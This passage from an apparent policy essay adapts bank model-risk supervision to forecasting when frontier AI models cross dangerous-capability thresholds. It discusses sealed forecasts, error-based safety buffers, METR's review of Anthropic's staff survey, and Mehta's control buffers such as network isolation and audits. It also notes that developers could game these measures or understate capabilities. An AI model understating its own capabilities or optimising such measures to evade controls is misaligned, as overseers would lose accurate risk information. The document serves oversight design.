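Unlike most of the forecasters in the previous section, a developer whose framework ties safeguards to a capability threshold has a decision to make and controls the tests that settle its questions. It can therefore plan the validation before it makes the forecast.

Suppose a developer will need stronger safeguards once one of its models can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Building those safeguards takes six months, and the developer wants to know how much it can trust its forecasts of when it will need them.

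### The event, the decision and the sealed forecast

The developer first defines the event precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it has happened. For example, a model crosses the threshold if it completes at least 20 of 40 named intrusion tasks in a test that an outside evaluator runs within 30 days of the end of training, with the model's safeguards off and a fixed computing budget for each task. The developer also writes down that it will start building safeguards when the chance that its next model crosses the threshold exceeds 10%, a cutoff it gets from the cost-loss rule. The forecast therefore has to be most reliable around 10%.

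The developer should record its forecast before training starts, because staff see partial results once training is under way, and a forecast made then is partly a measurement. Later forecasts are still useful but should be scored separately, since a forecaster who is accurate two weeks ahead may not be accurate six months ahead. The record should contain the probability of crossing the threshold, a probability for each of the 40 tasks, a range of dates for the first crossing, and the amount of computing power the developer plans to use. If the developer ends up using three times as much, the forecast may be too low only because the plan changed. An outside body can keep a sealed copy so that nobody revises a forecast afterwards or quietly drops it.

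Such a forecast will rely heavily on staff judgement, which bank regulators also want tested. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three American agencies recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. They add that when a model is based largely on expert opinion, this "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment". If a bank urgently needs a model it has not yet validated, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer with a new forecasting method could likewise use a wide safety buffer until the method has a track record.

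### Two tests and two repairs

After the test, the developer checks ranking and calibration separately, because errors in each need different corrections. Suppose its forecasts for the 40 tasks implied 12 successes and the model completes 20. If the successes are mostly tasks the developer rated as likely, the ranking is good and the probabilities were just too low overall. The developer can raise the odds on every task in its next forecast.

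Now suppose the model completes 12 tasks, as forecast, but the AUC is 0.55, barely better than chance. Shifting the odds can't improve the AUC. The developer forecast the total correctly but could barely predict which tasks the model would complete. It can still forecast when the model will cross a threshold defined by the total, but it shouldn't use its task forecasts to decide which dangerous skills to test first.

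Because results on different tasks are correlated, the eight extra successes in the first case count as roughly one observation. A developer that releases four major models a year therefore collects about four forecast errors a year. Five such developers could collect about twenty by pooling their errors, measured in a common unit such as months.

The developers could all be wrong together, though. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists connections between AI companies that resemble lending between banks: shared model designs, training data, cloud providers, test suites and software tools, and staff who move between companies. A pooled record would show how much these connections matter. Suppose that in one year abilities arrived four months earlier than all five developers had forecast, and in the next year they arrived one month later than all five had forecast. The forty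 errors would then provide little more information than two independent errors.

### Two evaluators, one model

When two evaluators test the same model separately, the gap between their scores shows how precise the measurement is. If the scores typically differ by 14 points, and the evaluators' errors are independent and similar in size, each is typically off by about 14 ÷ √2, or 10 points. Evaluators who use the same weak tools may agree and both be wrong, so it helps if they use different methods.

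*SS11/13*, a British supervisory statement on internal ratings from the PRA, describes a similar check for loans with too few defaults to test the ratings against. The bank checks whether its ratings rank the same borrowers in broadly the same order as an outside agency's. The PRA expects the bank not to adjust its ratings towards the agency's, which would make the agreement worthless as evidence. AI evaluators should likewise submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

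If one evaluator gets a model to complete a task and another doesn't, the developer should accept the success, because the failure may only reflect weak elicitation. If evaluators report different pass rates, the developer should repeat the test, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Deciding beforehand what a failure changes

A developer could commit itself in advance, as British supervisors expect banks to do:

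| Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| An ability arrives early, but the safeguards are ready | Adds the error to the record and recalculates the buffer |
| An ability arrives before the safeguards are ready | Holds the model back until they are, and has outsiders review the forecasting method |
| The model completes more tasks than forecast, beyond a set limit | Raises the odds in later forecasts |
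| The forecasts put tasks or models in the wrong order | Stops using the ranking to excuse models from tests |
| Evaluators differ by more than a set gap | Acts on the higher score until somebody explains the gap |
| There are too few results for any test | Applies fixed safeguards that don't depend on the forecast |

The developer has to state the limits and gaps as numbers. It should also require more evidence to relax a safeguard than to add one, because a missing safeguard usually does far more harm than a needless one.

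### A safety buffer from past errors

Suppose the developer has recorded ten forecasts of when its models would reach various levels of ability. The levels arrived −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 months early, where a negative number means the ability came late. The developer can use the largest error, seven months, as its buffer. Safeguards take six months to build, so it starts building them 6 + 7 = 13 months before a model is forecast to cross the threshold.

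The chance that this buffer is too small is easy to calculate if the ten past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the eleven is equally likely. The largest is then equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions, so the chance that it comes last is 1/11, or about 9%. In general, if there are no ties,

chance that the next error exceeds the kth largest of n past errors = k ÷ (n + 1)

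If the developer used the second-largest error, five months, the chance would be 2/11, or 18%. Reducing it to 5% would require 19 past errors, and reducing it to 1% would require 99, which would take about 25 years to collect at four a year.

This method doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution or any other particular one. But it doesn't show how far the next error could exceed seven months, so the developer still needs a plan, such as delaying the release, for the one case in eleven when it does.

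The ten errors must also be the complete record. A developer that left out its two worst forecasts would have a buffer of four months and overestimate how safe it was. The errors must come from enough separate occasions, too. If they came from five benchmarks on each of two models, and each model's errors were nearly identical across benchmarks, the next model's error would exceed those of both earlier models about one time in three.

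### When progress speeds up

Accelerating progress breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because a forecaster who extrapolates the old pace will make larger errors each time. The latest error is then more likely than the others to be the largest. Suppose the errors grow by an average of one month with each forecast, and the scatter around that trend is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. The next error then exceeds the largest of the previous ten about 39% of the time, compared with 9% without a trend.

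The developer could estimate the trend in its forecast errors and add it to the buffer. With this much scatter, though, an estimate based on ten errors could fall anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 months per forecast. The developer could instead use only recent errors, which are more relevant but fewer. With three errors, the next one has a one-in-four chance of exceeding them all, even if the pace is steady.

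A third option is to allow explicitly for a faster pace. If progress runs at a times the pace that the forecast assumes, the developer should start building when the forecast crossing is

a × building time + largest past error

months away.

| Pace compared with the forecast's assumption | Start building when the forecast crossing is |
|---|---|
| Same | 13 months away |
| 1.3 times | About 15 months away |
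| 2 times | 19 months away |
| 3 times | 25 months away |

The last three rows use METR's estimate for Anthropic and the two ends of its interval. A developer that has already included the faster pace in its forecasts shouldn't add it again here. Its past errors may also reflect some of the acceleration, in which case the formula counts part of it twice. This partial double counting seems acceptable, since safeguards that turn out to be early will probably be needed for a later model anyway.

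In the research that Gross and colleagues review, American banks' own trading models responded slowly to changing markets during the 2008 crisis. Statistical models that adjusted faster to recent volatility had fewer breaches (losses beyond the forecast threshold), and those breaches were less clustered. This supports giving recent errors extra weight when conditions change, though an AI developer has few recent errors to use.

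### What supervisors do when they cannot trust the estimate

A developer whose record is too short for any of these tests is like a bank that can't validate its estimates for some of its loans. Supervisors limit how much the bank can rely on those estimates. The mildest limits are the margin of conservatism and the minimum PD, both described earlier.

The output floor is stricter. Capital rules weight each loan by its riskiness and require capital in proportion to the weighted total, called risk-weighted assets. A bank with permission can calculate the weights from its own models, while other banks use a standard table. Under Britain's new rules, according to Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*, a bank's modelled total may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard method, with a phase-in until 2030. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion,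 the bank has to use £72.5 billion. If its models give £80 billion, the floor has no effect, even if the right figure is £110 billion.

Supervisors can also stop banks from using their own models. Under the PRA's *PS1/26* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks lose permission to model property loans that they expect to be repaid from rents and similar income. They must use the standard method or apply to sort these loans into preset categories. According to PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*, loans to governments also move to the standard method, and for loans to large companies banks may use only the "foundation" version of the internal approach. In that version, banks still estimate the probability of default, but supervisors set the share of a loan lost on default.

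The United States plans to go further. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that regulators proposed in March to replace the approaches that rely on internal models with a single standardised calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that the proposal also drops the 72.5% floor from an earlier American plan. A floor under banks' models has no purpose if the models no longer determine capital. The rules are not yet final, but Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed should adopt them this month.

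Each of these limits has a possible counterpart in AI:

| Limit on banks | Possible counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Margin of conservatism | A wider buffer when the record is short |
| Minimum PD | A lowest permitted probability for any new frontier model, such as 1% |
| Output floor | Basic safeguards for every model above a set training size, whatever its test results |
| No internal models | An outside body decides, for example on biological weapons |

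Under such limits, a developer has less reason to test well if it must apply the same safeguards whatever its tests show. The output floor preserves some of the incentive to build a good model, because a bank can still cut its total by up to 27.5%. A similar compromise for AI would let a developer with good evidence reduce a safeguard but not remove it.

### Why supervisors stopped trusting banks' numbers

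One reason for the British changes was that banks' calculations differed too much. The PRA quotes the Basel Committee's 2017 finding of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights. The Committee would have had no reason to worry about differences that matched the risks. Some variation does reflect real differences between banks' loans, though, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that banks disagreed about the same borrowers.

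Banks also had a reason to choose low estimates. Capital is expensive and, as the trading example showed, the penalty for understating losses can cost less than the capital saved. In the research Gross and colleagues review, the most popular trading model, which assumes that future returns will resemble past ones, does well in the usual backtests even though its breaches tend to cluster.

The evidence on what banks did is mixed. Several studies in the review found that banks overestimated their losses in calm periods, despite the incentive to underestimate them. Banks may have feared the supervisor more than they valued the savings, or they may have been slow to update their models. A supervisor can't tell from the incentive alone whether a particular bank's estimate is too high or too low, and needs outcomes or an independent estimate to find out.

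AI developers have a similar incentive to understate their models' capabilities, since crossing a threshold can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. They also have a reason to exaggerate them, because customers and investors pay for capable models. A developer could therefore describe the same model as very capable in its marketing and far from the threshold in its risk report. This is one more reason to choose the test before anybody knows the result.

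### Sixteen answers to one question

Current practice is far from the procedure above, as Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of automated research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model wasn't close to replacing an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was "very low", but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

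The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 0.1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Sixteen such answers couldn't show that the chance was below 1%, even if every respondent was perfectly calibrated. METR doubts that they were, based on its experiments on how AI affects programmers' work.

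Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant error in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the high answers creates bias, because it can lower the count but not raise it. The survey's introduction also described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs on "ruling out" the threshold.

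METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording and a larger sample, and that it either offer an option for chances below 1% or let respondents enter any percentage. METR also wanted Anthropic to track leading indicators such as the efficiency of its algorithms. It objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. Even a well-worded survey about replacing a researcher could miss this.

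METR based its agreement with "very low" on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any key field. Those were good reasons to believe the conclusion in late April, but Anthropic didn't have the record of public use when it released the model in February. By the time METR finished on 27 April, Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR wants later agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

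This was still more outside scrutiny than most companies' frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company scored more than 25% for outside input into its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored highest for letting outsiders repeat its evaluations, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%. All twelve scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity.

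A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. But Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do less than it promises, or more, as Anthropic did by working with METR. Their scoring dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### Buffers modelled on bank capital

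Mehta proposes to borrow more from banking than its tests. Under this plan, riskier AI systems would have to meet larger "buffers", which consist of controls such as network isolation, restricted tools, slower deployment and independent audits. The plan covers models that companies use internally, often before any public release. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

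effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, it scores 40 and needs stronger controls.

The formula usefully ranks deployments by possible damage, but it doesn't give a probability that anyone could compare with outcomes. Because its scales are relative, a model's score can also fall without the model becoming any safer. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy rating drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score halves. Mehta thinks a scale that moves with the industry suits the purpose. A fixed baseline would be better for deciding how much total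 risk to accept.

A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 100, while 200 hours by independent testers with full access to its internals count as 200. The measure thus gives more weight to testing with access that outside evaluators often lack. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

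The most useful part for forecasting is the timing. Mehta would raise the buffers when capabilities advance faster across the industry, as bank supervisors raise capital requirements during a credit boom. Mehta would measure this pace over weeks to a few quarters, but a model that crossed a preannounced threshold would trigger tighter controls at once. A developer could tie the pace factor in its own safety buffer to the same industry-wide measure, so that the buffer would grow before a string of bad forecasts made an increase necessary.

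### Gaming, false precision, secrecy and cost

Developers could optimise for these measures without reducing the risk. Mehta compares this to banks that chose favourable assumptions for their models, and suggests standard tables for assigning the factors, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and audits with penalties. (Mehta describes the output floor as a cap on banks' figures, but it is a minimum.)

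A developer could game a buffer based on past errors. It could forecast early dates for years, build a record in which no capability arrived sooner than forecast, and then switch to later dates while keeping the small buffer. A developer that changes its method should therefore have to apply the new method to the old cases and recalculate the errors. This makes gaming the buffer harder, but a developer could still adjust the new method to fit the old cases.

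False precision is a more basic worry. Mehta concedes that the measures are estimates built on other estimates and could look rigorous without being so. Finance has already had this problem. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Bank of England review of the 2008 crisis, which concluded that mathematical sophistication had ended up "providing false assurance". British regulators now expect banks to keep an inventory of their models, hold the board accountable for them and have an independent team challenge them.

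Mehta replies that pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone relied on them. Pilots can validate forecasts of threshold crossings, which can fail visibly, but not a probability of catastrophe. A developer that has validated its threshold forecasts should state plainly that it hasn't validated its probability of catastrophe. American bank regulators drew a similar boundary in their guidance, which isn't enforceable and excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on them separately.

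Companies have good reasons to keep some of the material secret, since a sealed forecast reveals training plans and a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that financial auditors and penetration testers already work with confidential information under strict terms. They propose that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and that the public gets a summary. For a forecasting record, a short summary could state how many forecasts the company made, how many ranges contained the result, and how large the worst error was. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between jobs in auditing and AI, and a body that checks the auditors.

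Cost and delay are the most practical objections. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that auditing a model's abilities is expensive, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly, while auditing a company's decision-making is cheaper and stays valid longer. They cite a major release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of abilities would happen about once every three releases. They therefore suggest auditing different things at different frequencies. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

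Strict requirements could also favour the largest companies, which can best afford them, so Mehta would scale the requirements to a developer's capabilities and reach. Keeping the forecasting record adds little work, since writing down 40 probabilities takes a few hours and the developer runs most of the tests anyway. Human trials and second evaluators are expensive, but a developer can reserve them for models whose forecasts are close to the cutoff.
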